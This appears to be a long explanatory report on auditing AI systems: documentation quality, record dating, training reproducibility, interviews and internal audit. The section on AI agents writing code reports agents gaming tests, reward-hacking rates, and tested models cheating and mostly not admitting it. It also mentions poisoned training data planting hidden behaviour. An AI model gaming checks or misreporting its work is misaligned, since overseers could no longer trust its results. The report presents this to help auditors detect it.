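Most of the research on this covers model cards, because thousands of them are public. The largest early study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as it stood in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (43 per cent) had a card, and these accounted for about 90 per cent of all downloads. A program searched each card for keywords that marked the usual sections. It found a training section in 74 per cent of cards, a limitations section in 17 per cent and an evaluation section in 15 per cent. For the hundred most downloaded models, those figures were 39 per cent for limitations and 47 per cent for evaluation. The evaluation sections tended to give one overall score, without the breakdown by group that model cards were invented to provide.

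A keyword search can't show whether a section has any real content. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined a later snapshot, from July 2024, with 461,181 cards. Only 64,116 of these, or 14 per cent, had a section related to risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the site's default template in place. After exact copies were removed, 2,672 cards had a risk section of their own, roughly one card in 170. Copying isn't always wrong, since a slightly adapted model inherits most of the original's risks, but a copied section is no evidence that the developer thought about those risks.

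The numbers depend heavily on which model cards researchers pick and how they count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 per cent of 100 sampled cards, but only about a fifth covered interpretability. The figure for evaluation metrics is far above the one from Liang and colleagues. Many models on Hugging Face are hobby projects that nobody would audit.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the index's most recent edition. It scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses its main data sources, its risk evaluations and its policy on retaining users' data. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing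 power, and how people use the models after release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so an outsider can't tell how much of a good test score comes from memorization.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two years aren't directly comparable because the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre that runs the project. Some of the decline still reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent. The index measures only what companies publish, so a company with a poor score may have excellent files that an auditor with inside access could read,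 or it may have nothing to publish.

Developers write little documentation. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that many developers, who often juggle several projects, regard it as slow and optional, and that few rules specify what they must record. This is changing for some systems, for example through the technical documentation that EU law requires. Such rules give developers a reason to write the documents, but also a reason to write them just before an audit rather than during development.

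### How to tell when a document was written

Liang and colleagues tested whether better documentation would increase downloads of AI models. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and their downloads rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. Each card ran to about 600 words and took 40 minutes on average to write. If one person can document 42 models that quickly after they were built, a complete and well-written card isn't evidence that the developers considered its contents during development.

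The auditor wants a *contemporaneous record*, one that people made when they did the work. For example, the supplier of the benefits tool might hand over a failure analysis dated 3 March, two months before the design was final.

The date on a design document's cover proves almost nothing about when the document was written. The auditor should ask for the original file, with its author and creation date, and for evidence of the date that the author doesn't control, such as an email to the ethics board with the file attached or a reply from the hospital that read it. The code's version history can provide another date to check against. Galdon Clavell's checklist also includes a digital signature over each version of the AI component. A signature shows that the files haven't changed since they were signed, but it establishes the date only if an independent party confirms when they were signed.

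Earlier versions of a design document can help show whether the team used it. A team that uses a failure analysis keeps changing it, for instance by adding a risk when a prototype fails or raising a rating after a complaint. A document written in one afternoon usually has a single version, or several that differ only in spelling. It may also contain information its author couldn't have had at the time, such as a June test result in a document dated March. A list of risks that matches later events too closely is also suspicious, because people predicting dangers list some that never materialise and miss some that do. "Datasheets for Datasets", by Gebru and colleagues, asks dataset creators to read all the questions before they collect any data and to answer each group at the relevant stage, so a datasheet whose answers all date from the same day didn't follow the method.

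The best test is whether the document changed a decision. The auditor can pick the row about handwritten medical reports and look for what happened next. Perhaps the design from late March sends those claims to a caseworker without ranking them, and the minutes list the failure analysis as the reason. The auditor can also start from an important decision, such as the choice of training data, and ask what the people who made it had in front of them. A company that prepared its documents for the audit will have prepared the easy links from document to decision, but it can't know which decisions the auditor will pick.

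A document written late can still be useful. Raji and colleagues expect gaps in the documentation, and let auditors either require the product team to fill them afterwards or write the missing documents themselves. A datasheet written last week can accurately describe what is in the data today, but it can't show that anyone knew or cared about this when they chose the data. It should carry the date it was actually written. If the auditor wrote the document, they also shouldn't count it as evidence of the team's diligence.

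### When AI writes the documents

Language models have made all of these documents easy to produce. They have also made a document's history easy to fake, since a model can write a dozen drafts with plausible doubts and corrections as easily as one. The auditor should therefore rely less on how a document reads and more on decisions and on dates recorded outside the document.

But a company can also use AI to write the records honestly, during the work. *Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a method in which AI agents do most of the engineering. One agent breaks a person's request down into requirements, and a second checks that they are feasible. A third writes the code while a fourth designs tests from the requirements, without seeing the code. A fifth runs the tests, and a sixth records the reasons for each design choice. A human must approve the requirements before the agents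 start building, and the result before release.

Koch and Wellbrock tried this on one small project, about 500 lines of ordinary software for testing electronic hardware. Over two rounds, the agents produced six types of audit document as a by-product: a requirements specification, a table tracing requirements to code and tests, a test log, an explanation of the decisions, a risk register, and a validation summary. The human engineer typed six prompts per round. At the end, the software met all eight requirements and passed all 54 tests. Koch and Wellbrock estimate that the documents would otherwise take three to five days of work.

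This is good evidence that software agents can keep records while they work, which removes the usual excuse for not having any. It is weaker evidence that the records would satisfy an auditor. Koch and Wellbrock evaluated their own method, and no outside auditor has confirmed that the documents meet the quality standard they had in mind. The first round ended with every requirement passed, although its tests didn't check how the software handled invalid input. An auditor who saw only that round's paperwork would have found a full set of documents and a perfect score. In the second round, the checking agent found ten faults, six of them major, including gaps in the handling of invalid input.

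The explanation of the decisions is the hardest of the six to interpret. By Koch and Wellbrock's estimate, the engineer made about a tenth of the decisions about the software's architecture. For the rest, one AI agent recorded reasons in the file for another agent's choices. Those reasons may be accurate, and they are correctly dated, but they can't show that a person weighed anything, which is usually what an audit of a human-centric principle needs to establish. An auditor of such a project should concentrate on how long the engineer spent on each of the two approvals, what they read, and whether they ever sent anything back.

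Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets, because writing one is meant to make a dataset's creators think and perhaps change their plans. That objection has some merit, but reading an AI draft can also prompt thought. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts a risk report for a model from existing model cards and 649 real incidents. In one study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for a media industry task, using either a drafted report or an ordinary model card. Those with the report justified their choice better and decided more cautiously. The choice had no consequences, and the participants were selecting a finished model, not building one. Even so, the result suggests that auditors should care more about whether someone used a document than about whether a person or an AI wrote it.

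### A document that nobody used

A document that nobody read can count against an organisation much more than in its favour. Suppose the impact assessment for the benefits tool is genuine, thorough and correctly dated, but was filed unread. It proves that the office, or its supplier, had the information. If the assessment was reassuring, it is very weak evidence that the office followed its principle, because the purchase would have gone ahead whatever it said. If it warned that people with mental illness would often end up at the back of the queue, and the office bought the tool without mentioning this, it is strong evidence that the office broke its principle.

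The auditor should write a criterion that the existence of a document can't satisfy on its own. For example, it could require that the people who approved the purchase received the impact assessment before they decided, and recorded an answer to every severe risk in it. If the criterion required only that the office carried out an impact assessment, having an assessment on file would be enough to meet it.

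An auditor can't fairly expect every document to change something, because people sometimes read an assessment carefully and rightly conclude that the plan is fine. It is hard to tell this from indifference in a single project, but easier across many. If an organisation has completed 30 impact assessments and none of them delayed, altered or stopped anything, either its plans were remarkably good or the assessments had no influence on them. The auditor can then ask to see the projects that the organisation turned down.

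## What machine records and repeated runs can prove

Software records much of AI development automatically, storing the time, files and settings when a programmer saves a change, starts a training run or releases a model. These records are usually better evidence than handwritten design documents, because nobody had to remember to write them and a forger would have to alter several systems consistently. They also allow *re-performance*, in which the auditor repeats a step to see whether it gets the same result.

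### The records that development leaves behind

| Record | What it contains | What an auditor can check with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code history | Every saved change, with its author, time and reviewers | Whether someone reviewed a change before release |
| Experiment log | The settings, data version and scores of each training run, including failures | How many models the team tried, and which it rejected |
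| Data lineage | Where each dataset came from and how people or programs changed it | Whether forbidden or outdated data got into training |
| Training settings | Learning rate, random seed, software versions, hardware | Whether a repeated run follows the same procedure |
| Evaluation results | Scores, with the test data and scoring script that produced them | Whether anyone tested the requirement |
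| Approvals | Who approved which version, and when | Whether the right person decided in time |
| Signed model file | The model with a fingerprint and a digital signature | Whether the running model is the approved one |

The fingerprint is a *hash*, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in the model changes the hash. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose signing the training records and tying them to the model's hash, so that nobody can pass them off as another model's. Under their proposal, which they have yet to test, a company would quarantine any model that arrived without enough evidence.

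Data lineage doesn't show whether the developers were allowed to use the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on managing data, uses *provenance* for a wider record that also covers who created the data, under what authority and with what rights attached. If the lineage of the benefits tool shows that 60,000 old claims went into training, the provenance should show whether the office had the right to use them for this.

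The log of a training run is the only authoritative record of how a model was made. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a team can't replace a lost log by training the model again, because the second run takes a slightly different course. With ordinary software, a team can often replace a lost build log by building the program again.

### Tracing one released model back to its data

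Suppose the benefits office runs version 3.2 of the ranking tool, and the supplier's requirement allows at most 2 per cent of urgent claims to land in the bottom fifth of the queue. The auditor computes the hash of the file on the office's server and looks it up in the supplier's model registry, a catalogue of released models. The entry should lead to one training run, and the run to its code, settings and dataset version. The auditor can trace the dataset back to the script that removed duplicates, the assessors who labelled the claims, and the claims themselves. The registry entry should also lead to a test result, and from there to the signed requirement.

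*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training large language models, describes a chain of records kept through two stages of training, then conversion, deployment and evaluation. Each stage writes a record next to the files it describes and puts a copy in a central registry, so the history survives if the registry is unavailable.

The chain tends to break at handovers. Before release, an engineer may compress the model by storing its numbers with fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper computers. Cesarano and Monperrus note that this can change the model's behaviour, yet people often keep using the old name. The supplier's test result then comes from a different model from the one ranking claims. A cut-off score stored in a separate file causes a similar problem, because someone can change it without touching the model. *AcroMELD* (2026) describes a system for recovering PDF forms, which avoids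 this by using hashes to tie the model and its cut-off together before the final report.

Data sources also change without notice, for instance when a vendor starts cleaning its records differently. If the developers used AI to rewrite the data, comparing texts may no longer reveal the source, so the auditor depends on recorded links between datasets, as *Tracing the Roots* (2026) argues. Code records can be incomplete too. *Selective Hypergraph Refinement for Frozen Graph Clustering* (2026) reports that its records don't preserve the exact code versions of three models it built on. It also doesn't count an unknown as a pass, which is a good rule for auditors.

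The link to the requirement is often the weakest, because it depends on a person's decision about which candidate to release. Cesarano and Monperrus want the lineage to include thresholds and release rules, since changing a threshold can put a different model into use even when the data and training stay the same.

In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) found several problems in an archived study that compared AI models that write reports on chest X-rays. Every model was supposed to receive two different prompts. The records labelled 60 requests to Claude as "A" or "B", but the program had sent the same third prompt each time. Four X-rays had reached the models with black and white reversed, and the log listed two empty files as successes.

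Kozłowski asks for separate evidence of what a team intended, executed, observed, analysed, reported and released. A label is evidence of what someone intended, but only the request itself shows what ran. Kozłowski could correct the study's arithmetic from the stored results, but withdraws the original claims because no reanalysis could recover a comparison that was never run. Kozłowski also treats a missing record differently from a contradictory one. If nobody stored which model version answered, the auditor can't credit the result to a version, but has no evidence that the wrong one ran.

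### Repeating a training run

Some steps should give the same result every time. If the auditor reruns the script that removed duplicate claims, the output should have the same hash as the stored dataset. Training can give different results even with the same code and data, because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the answer. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 from left to right, but to 1.01 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. Graphics chips split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that varies with the hardware. Over millions of steps, these differences grow into a different model. Developers can often make a run repeatable on one machine, but not across different hardware.

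The auditor therefore needs a *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as a match, and should set it by measuring how much results vary when the recorded procedure is repeated. For example, the auditor might train the ranking model ten times by that procedure, changing only the random seed. Suppose that on average 2.6 per cent of urgent claims are ranked in the bottom fifth, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Another run of the same procedure should then give a figure between about 2.1 and 3.1 per cent, 19 times out of 20. If the supplier reported 1.8 per cent for version 3.2, its result doesn't match.

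The tolerance has to apply to the measure named in the requirement, because a wide tolerance on overall accuracy could hide a large difference for one group of claimants.

A mismatch shows that the records don't explain the released model, but it doesn't prove fraud. Somebody may have cleaned the data by hand or forgotten to record a setting. The supplier may have trained the model 50 times and released the luckiest run, which the experiment log should show. The auditor can ask the supplier to repeat the run on the supplier's own machines. If the supplier can't reproduce the 1.8 per cent either, the auditor can at least report that the records are incomplete.

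A match shows that the recorded procedure can produce such a model, but not that the supplier followed it. A model trained on extra, forbidden data might get the same score.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) checks the original training run in pieces. The developer posts a full plan before training and saves the model's state at regular points. After each pass through the data, the developer also posts a hash of those saved states to a ledger that reveals later alterations. The verifier picks short stretches at random, repeats them from the saved state, and measures how far each result is from the recorded one. The tolerance for this difference comes from repeating stretches of the verifier's own run.

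In tests on three kinds of small network, SciCheck wrongly rejected at most 4.4 per cent of honest runs. If a developer had invented a fifth of a run, checking ten random stretches would expose this about 89 per cent of the time. Statistics about the run were not enough by themselves to show that it was honest, because a forger could copy them from genuine training. The whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once. The networks had at most 500,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model, so the error rates and the relative amount of computation may be different for larger models.

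Random checks are also much more likely to catch a largely invented run than minor tampering. A few poisoned examples can give a model a hidden behaviour, and the verifier may never pick the stretch of training that contains them. *ReplayAudit* (2026) adds that someone who knows the tolerance can make many small changes that each stay within it.

The alternative is to remove the variation. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters after fixing the order of every calculation. They published the data, the code and regular saved states, so anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary computer and expect exactly the same numbers. This check would expose undisclosed training data. But training was about five times slower than with standard software. The model was also trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model,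 and it performed worse. A developer has to choose this method before training starts, so an auditor who arrives later can't ask for it.

### Finding a target that someone chose after the results

Suppose the hospital's developers are training the model that warns about dangerous drug combinations. Their records contain these entries:

| Date | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 2 March | Signed requirement: the model must catch at least 90% of dangerous prescriptions |
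| 9 March to 3 April | 24 training runs; the best, run 17, catches 83% |
| 6 April | A programmer adds overall accuracy to the scoring script |
| 7 April | New requirement: the model must classify at least 98% of all prescriptions correctly |
| 8 April | Run 17 scores 98.6% on the new measure; a manager approves it for release |

The final report correctly says that the model met its accuracy requirement of 98 per cent. But the model misses about one dangerous prescription in six, and a model that never warned anyone could also have met the new requirement. The auditor finds this out by comparing the dates in three systems: the history of the requirement, the history of the scoring script and the experiment log.

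A late change can be honest, because the pharmacists may have found a real fault in the old measure. The auditor should look for a reason recorded at the time and a test on data the team hadn't used before. *Beyond Hardware* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, applies a similar rule to its own training runs. The log includes crashes and restarts, and the researchers may not pick a run by its final performance unless they disclose the choice and test the run on fresh data.

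All of this depends on the log being complete. SciCheck's ledger, for instance, keeps every attempt that a developer submits, but the developer can experiment beforehand without recording any of it. An auditor can look for gaps in the run numbers, or compare the log with the bill for computing time. If the cloud provider charged for 900 hours and the logged runs account for 500, the team needs to explain the other 400.

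### Retraining and continuous auditing

Each retraining produces a new model, which the last audit didn't cover. An office that retrains its ranking tool every month can't pay for a full audit each time. In *continuous auditing*, programs examine every new version and report exceptions to the auditor. They might check that the running model is the approved one, that no test claims got into the training data, and that results haven't worsened for any group. A company can run the same checks for its own purposes, but they count as an audit only if the auditor sets the rules and the company can't suppress the exceptions.

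In *Keeping AI in Check*, Brackmann proposes a repeating cycle for such audits. The organisation defines the scope, collects and assesses evidence, plans improvements and implements them, and each phase adds documents to a shared store. Brackmann built the model from 57 papers because the existing frameworks seemed too general or covered too little of software development. Nobody has evaluated it in a real organisation yet.

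A person still needs to review some changes. A sensible rule would let the programs handle retraining on newer claims of the same kind, but require the auditor's review when the supplier adds a data source, changes the measure or switches to a different underlying model.

The checks need testing too. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written Russian, had a rule for replacing a faulty analysis plan and keeping the old one on file with the reason for the change. When the researchers first needed the rule, they found that their program would have halted instead of switching to the new plan. They then replaced the plan five times in one day, once because an analysis had divided the data differently from the registered scheme. An auditor can look for faults in the checks by submitting a deliberately bad model and seeing whether the system blocks it.

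### Bought-in models and components

Few developers build everything themselves. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for running an AI system, which relied on 11,508 other software packages. Together, the projects and packages contained about 392 million lines of code, more than any auditor could read.

Faults can also arise between parts that work well separately. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that examine how an AI system's parts and surroundings fit together. They identify three places to look, and the benefits office has all three. The software that reads forms might pass a wrong date to the ranking model. Caseworkers might misunderstand what a rank means. A language model bought from another company might leave a diagnosis out of its summary of a medical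 report, so the ranking model never receives it.

The third case got the least attention. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 58 documents covered general-purpose or generative AI, and only about a quarter discussed any involvement by outside vendors. Model providers and the companies that build on their models rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard, and about two-thirds proposed a method without applying it. Davis and colleagues ran their searches in late 2024, so more recent work may be better.

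A supplier can also change its model without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months. Customers had no way to return to the old version. If this happened to the language model that summarises medical reports, the office's own records would show no change.

The office can protect itself partly through a contract that requires a fixed model version, notice of changes and a right to see development records. It can also run the model every day on a few hundred old reports whose correct summaries are known. This would probably reveal a large change within a day, though it won't show how the supplier built the model. If the office stores the model version with each ranking, as ISO/IEC 5338 suggests, it can also find the affected claimants when a fault is discovered.

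### When AI agents write the code

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Google DeepMind reported the same month that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two figures are compatible, because a person can steer a change without writing any of it, but neither measures how carefully anyone read the code.

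A code history shows that someone's account approved a change. If an engineer approved 60 changes of 200 lines in an eight-hour day, they would have had to read 25 lines a minute without a break, so the approvals are poor evidence of review. Comments that identify a specific fault are better evidence, as are changes the reviewer sent back. The auditor can also plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch, as with the wrong rankings at the benefits office. The auditor should also check that the agent can't approve its own work through a person's account.

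Some changes need more scrutiny than others. If a change to the benefits tool can affect a claim's rank, a reasonable criterion would require a named person to record, before release, what the change does and how they checked it. A change to the colour of a button can be released after automated tests alone.

Many reviewers will check the tests instead of reading all the code, which is risky if the agent cheats. An agent told to make the prescription program refuse excessive doses could write code that recognises the test order and refuses only that one. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents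 Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

Suppose that honest attempts pass 80 per cent of the time and that cheating always works. At the lowest of these cheating rates, about one pass in 100 comes from cheating. At 8 per cent it is one in ten, and at the highest rate two in three. A company's own rate could be quite different, since it depends on the tasks and on how easy cheating is. An auditor should therefore ask which model wrote the code and what access it had to the tests.

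Agents may cheat more in teams than alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated without any example to copy. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent did. Auditors want a log of every rejected attempt, but agents that can read the log may learn how to cheat. It is probably safest to keep the full log where only people can see it.

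Asking an agent whether it cheated is not much help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can also miss cheating, and instead plants shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. An auditor could do the same in a company's development system. The auditor should run the final tests with cases the agents have never seen, on a machine they can't alter, and check the code history for changes to the tests.

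### What the records leave out

Machine records show what people and programs did, but seldom why. If the hospital's team rejected a run that worked better for elderly patients, the log would show the rejection, but not whether they rejected it for being too slow or for a fault that nobody wrote down. The team could add a field for reasons to the log, but a reason entered there is no more reliable than one in a design document.

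A result can also be wrong even when the records behind it are complete. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) links every measured figure to a recorded run, but states that this shows where a number came from "and nothing beyond that", since the labels or the code could still be wrong. Similarly, a log can accurately record that training data passed a safety screening, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that data can pass such a screening and still make a model misaligned.

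## What interviews and observation inside the company can prove

Developers can often explain why their team rejected a design, even if nobody wrote the reason down. Auditors therefore question the people who built a system, and sometimes watch them work. Under METI's standards, interviews aren't sufficient proof, since people forget, guess and protect themselves. But they may be the only evidence auditors have to start from when they examine decisions about what a system is for and whose needs come first.

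Suppose the supplier of the benefits tool once considered a simpler product that flagged urgent claims and left the rest of the queue alone. The sales team thought a full ranking would sell better, and somebody dropped the simpler product in a phone call. The design file describes only the ranking tool. If an auditor asks what else the company considered, a developer may mention the simpler product, and the auditor can then look for traces of it, such as an abandoned prototype in the code history. A prototype would be good evidence that the option existed, but the auditor would still be relying on the developer's memory for why it was dropped.

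An interview is stronger evidence of what people know now. If the auditor asks five team leaders at the benefits office who may switch the tool off and gets four different answers, the off switch isn't a working safeguard, however clear the manual is.

Interviews are less useful when no person made the decision. For example, the engineer in Koch and Wellbrock's project might have little to tell an auditor about the design choices that AI agents made.

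### An interview method tried on two systems

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for outside auditors that relies heavily on interviews. They call it "assurance" because they associate "audit" with looking for faults after the event, but it is still an audit under IEEE's definition.

The auditor first identifies a named person for each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users, and the people the system affects. A *responsibility matrix* plots these roles against the stages of the system's life, from idea to monitoring after release. Each cell should state how much responsibility a role had at that stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the answers differ between projects. The auditor uses the matrix to decide whom to question closely, and about what.

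The auditor asks everyone some general questions about each stage, such as what they were responsible for, what they would change, and who should have owned the key decisions. Comparing the answers can reveal disagreements, for instance if the leader names the developer as the owner and the developer names the leader. Other questions depend on the role. The auditor asks leaders which alternatives without AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down. Developers have to explain why they didn't choose a model that is easier to interpret, and deployers have to explain how they work out who benefits and who is harmed.

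The auditor also collects data, code, models and documents, and then rates the system with a *maturity matrix*. This has 41 items, each with two ratings on a four-level scale. The "process" rating comes from the interviews, and the "outcome" rating comes from the material. The item on responding to harm is one of the most relevant to human control:

| Level | Process | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
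| 1. Lagging | The team has not considered what to do if the model causes harm | No system for detecting harm or switching the model off |
| 2. Basic | The team has a limited plan, for example one without the option of switching the model off | Basic safeguards, and a procedure for returning to an earlier version that nobody may have tested |
| 3. Intermediate | For the likeliest and most serious situations, the plan includes switching off, rolling back or overruling the model | Automated alerts, and a tested procedure with assigned roles |
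| 4. Industry-leading | The plan covers a sufficient range of situations | The same, with real-time monitoring and logs of incidents, decisions and results |

The 82 ratings lead to one of four grades. Grade 1 means the auditor didn't get enough access to judge. Grade 2 means the system falls short of basic expectations, grade 3 that it meets them without showing best practice, and grade 4 that it follows best practice throughout. The weakest item determines the grade. A single "lagging" rating puts the whole system in grade 2, and a single item that the auditor couldn't rate for lack of access puts it in grade 1, so a company can't improve its grade by hiding a weakness. The rules are less strict for grade 4, which requires only "intermediate" ratings throughout.

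Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had since abandoned. They interviewed four people who had worked on it. The other was a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. For this one they interviewed seven people: one leader, three who each worked on design, development and deployment, and three end users. Each interview took one to two hours.

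In the document-tagging project, a designer said the team had built something that "no one was asking for". The company had not properly consulted the employees whose daily work the tool was meant to support. The tool was poorly received in testing, and the company never put it into use. A leader said the project came about because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. In the housing project, one end user wanted concrete information about the tool's effects on people but found no way to get it.

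An auditor would be unlikely to learn any of this from a training log, but the testimony has two weaknesses. The leader who explained the company's motive gave a second-hand account, having joined later to help with modelling problems and taken no part in the decision to build the tool. Kim and colleagues also interviewed none of the tagging tool's intended users, so the statement that nobody asked for it comes only from its makers. That statement is still fairly credible, because people seldom invent a story that makes their own work look pointless, but an auditor would want to check the project's early emails for a request from users.

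Staff turnover made things worse. The housing tool had been through three development teams, and one interviewee found it hard to answer questions about work from long ago. Kim and colleagues conclude that if money is short, outside assessors should come in while the organisation is still discussing the idea. At that stage, people still remember their reasons, and a bad project is cheap to stop.

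The pilots tested only half of the method. Kim and colleagues collected no data, code, performance results or documents, so they couldn't check what people told them. If they had applied their own rules strictly, both systems would have received grade 1. They also didn't interview anyone who needed housing. They refined the matrix on the first system and applied it themselves, so the pilots don't show whether two independent auditors would agree on a rating. Auditors seem likely to disagree, since many levels differ only by words such as "some" and "most".

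Six experts from finance, the car industry and a nonprofit also judged the method after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it complete and easy to learn, though several expected auditors to make mistakes or reach different judgements. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. Participants suggested replacing some interviews with emails to save time. This would lose much of the benefit of interviewing, because an auditor can't notice a hesitation and ask about it by email, and a manager or lawyer can edit the answer before it goes out.

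### Watching the work as it happens

People also make past decisions sound neater than they were. In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Wu argues that later interviews and official documents tend to miss the competing options and the reasons for the final choice. Wu proposes that a trained observer join the lab while the team is working and keep an *ethnographic audit trail*, a dated record of what the developers did, whom they consulted, what they rejected and why. Software already logs the changes developers make, and the observer would record the conversations behind them.

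From October to December 2023, Wu studied the AI team of a foundation that trains diplomats, to show what such a record could capture. The Belgrade team was building a system to summarise international conferences and had to decide what makes a good summary. A linguist taught the developers to break conversations into questions and answers. A debater taught them to break the answers into key points and supporting facts. A colleague who had covered the same conference for years only wanted to know what was new. Each of them influenced what the system would treat as important, but an auditor reading the code would see only technical instructions.

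The team's manager worried that the system's chatbot might present a politician's personal opinion as a country's official position. The chatbot retrieved passages similar in meaning to the question, but couldn't determine from a short passage whether the speaker was in office at the time. The manager described this as a performance problem. Wu considers it an ethical problem too, because it could mislead users about a government's position. An auditor who searched the project's files for the word "ethics" would probably have missed the problem.

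This is a good argument for observation, but Wu acknowledges that it doesn't test the proposed method. It covers one small lab, and full-time observers are expensive. Wu also couldn't keep copies of most of the technical material, so another auditor couldn't check the account against it.

Independence is a bigger difficulty. Wu was a paid intern at the foundation during the research, and wrote a script that told one of the models how to summarise a panel discussion. NASA doesn't let people audit work they have taken part in, so under its rule Wu couldn't have audited the result. But the foundation gave Wu access partly because Wu was useful to it. Wu noticed that observers with more programming skill win more trust and see more of the technical work. Helping the team therefore lets an observer learn more, but makes them less suitable as an auditor. One solution would be for the observer to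 keep the record and somebody else to judge it.

Developers may also behave differently because someone is watching. Wu didn't measure this effect, but Srigley and colleagues reported in 2014 that staff at a Toronto hospital used hand-sanitiser dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. A developer could similarly raise more objections than usual in a design meeting with an auditor present.

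An auditor can partly correct for this by comparing the weeks of observation with the months before. Suppose reviewers at the benefits tool's supplier sent back one code change in 50 before the observer arrived and one in 10 afterwards. The auditor should then take the earlier figure as normal practice. Observation also proves bad practice better than good, because a team that ignores a safety objection while an auditor is in the room probably does so at other times too.

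### What an internal auditor could see at a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have strong reasons to keep outsiders out, because an auditor who leaked a model or details of its safeguards could help a competitor or a criminal. One alternative is *internal audit*, a department that checks the company's own controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks.

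*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes possible designs rather than current practice. It focuses on catastrophic risk, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but much of the design would also suit an audit of human control.

AI audits can be done at three levels. A model-level audit examines what the model can and will do, for example whether a filter reliably blocks dangerous answers. It gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and quickly goes out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. A system-level audit examines the arrangements around the model, such as who can copy it and whether anyone responds to an alarm. A governance-level audit examines who makes the decisions and who can stop them.

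Governance-level audits are the cheapest of the three kinds of audit because they depend mainly on interviews and documents. Gomez and colleagues warn that they can miss how systems work in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures but had not fixed known security holes, which an auditor who spoke only to the directors might have missed.

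The auditor at such a company might need four types of information. *Structural* information, such as policies and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself. *Procedural* information, such as system documentation, shows how it plans to carry this out. *Operational* information, such as interviews, demonstrations and incident records, shows what people really do. *Technical* information includes the model's parameters, test results and logs. Gomez and colleagues argue that without operational information, an auditor can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works.

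They also list evidence for each phase of a model's life. The table gives one example per phase.

| Phase | Evidence | Type | What the auditor checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance and strategy | Unredacted minutes of the board and risk committee | Structural | Whether a release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |
| Data governance | Records of the data that filters removed | Procedural | Whether the filters caught known kinds of harmful content |
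| Model development | Saved parameters of unreleased models | Technical | Whether the company released the same version that it tested for safety |
| Evaluation before release | Full reports of attempts to make the model misbehave | Operational | Whether the repairs deal with the cause or only with the particular prompts |
| Monitoring after release | Incident reports | Operational | Whether incidents led to changes in the model, the safeguards or the policy |

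All 13 examples in the full list are documents, files or logs. Interviews appear only in a separate sample plan for a 100-day audit of the company's tests for dangerous hacking abilities, which includes conversations with the people who ran the tests. An audit of human-centric principles would need to rely more on interviews, because questions about purpose and priorities come up in every phase.

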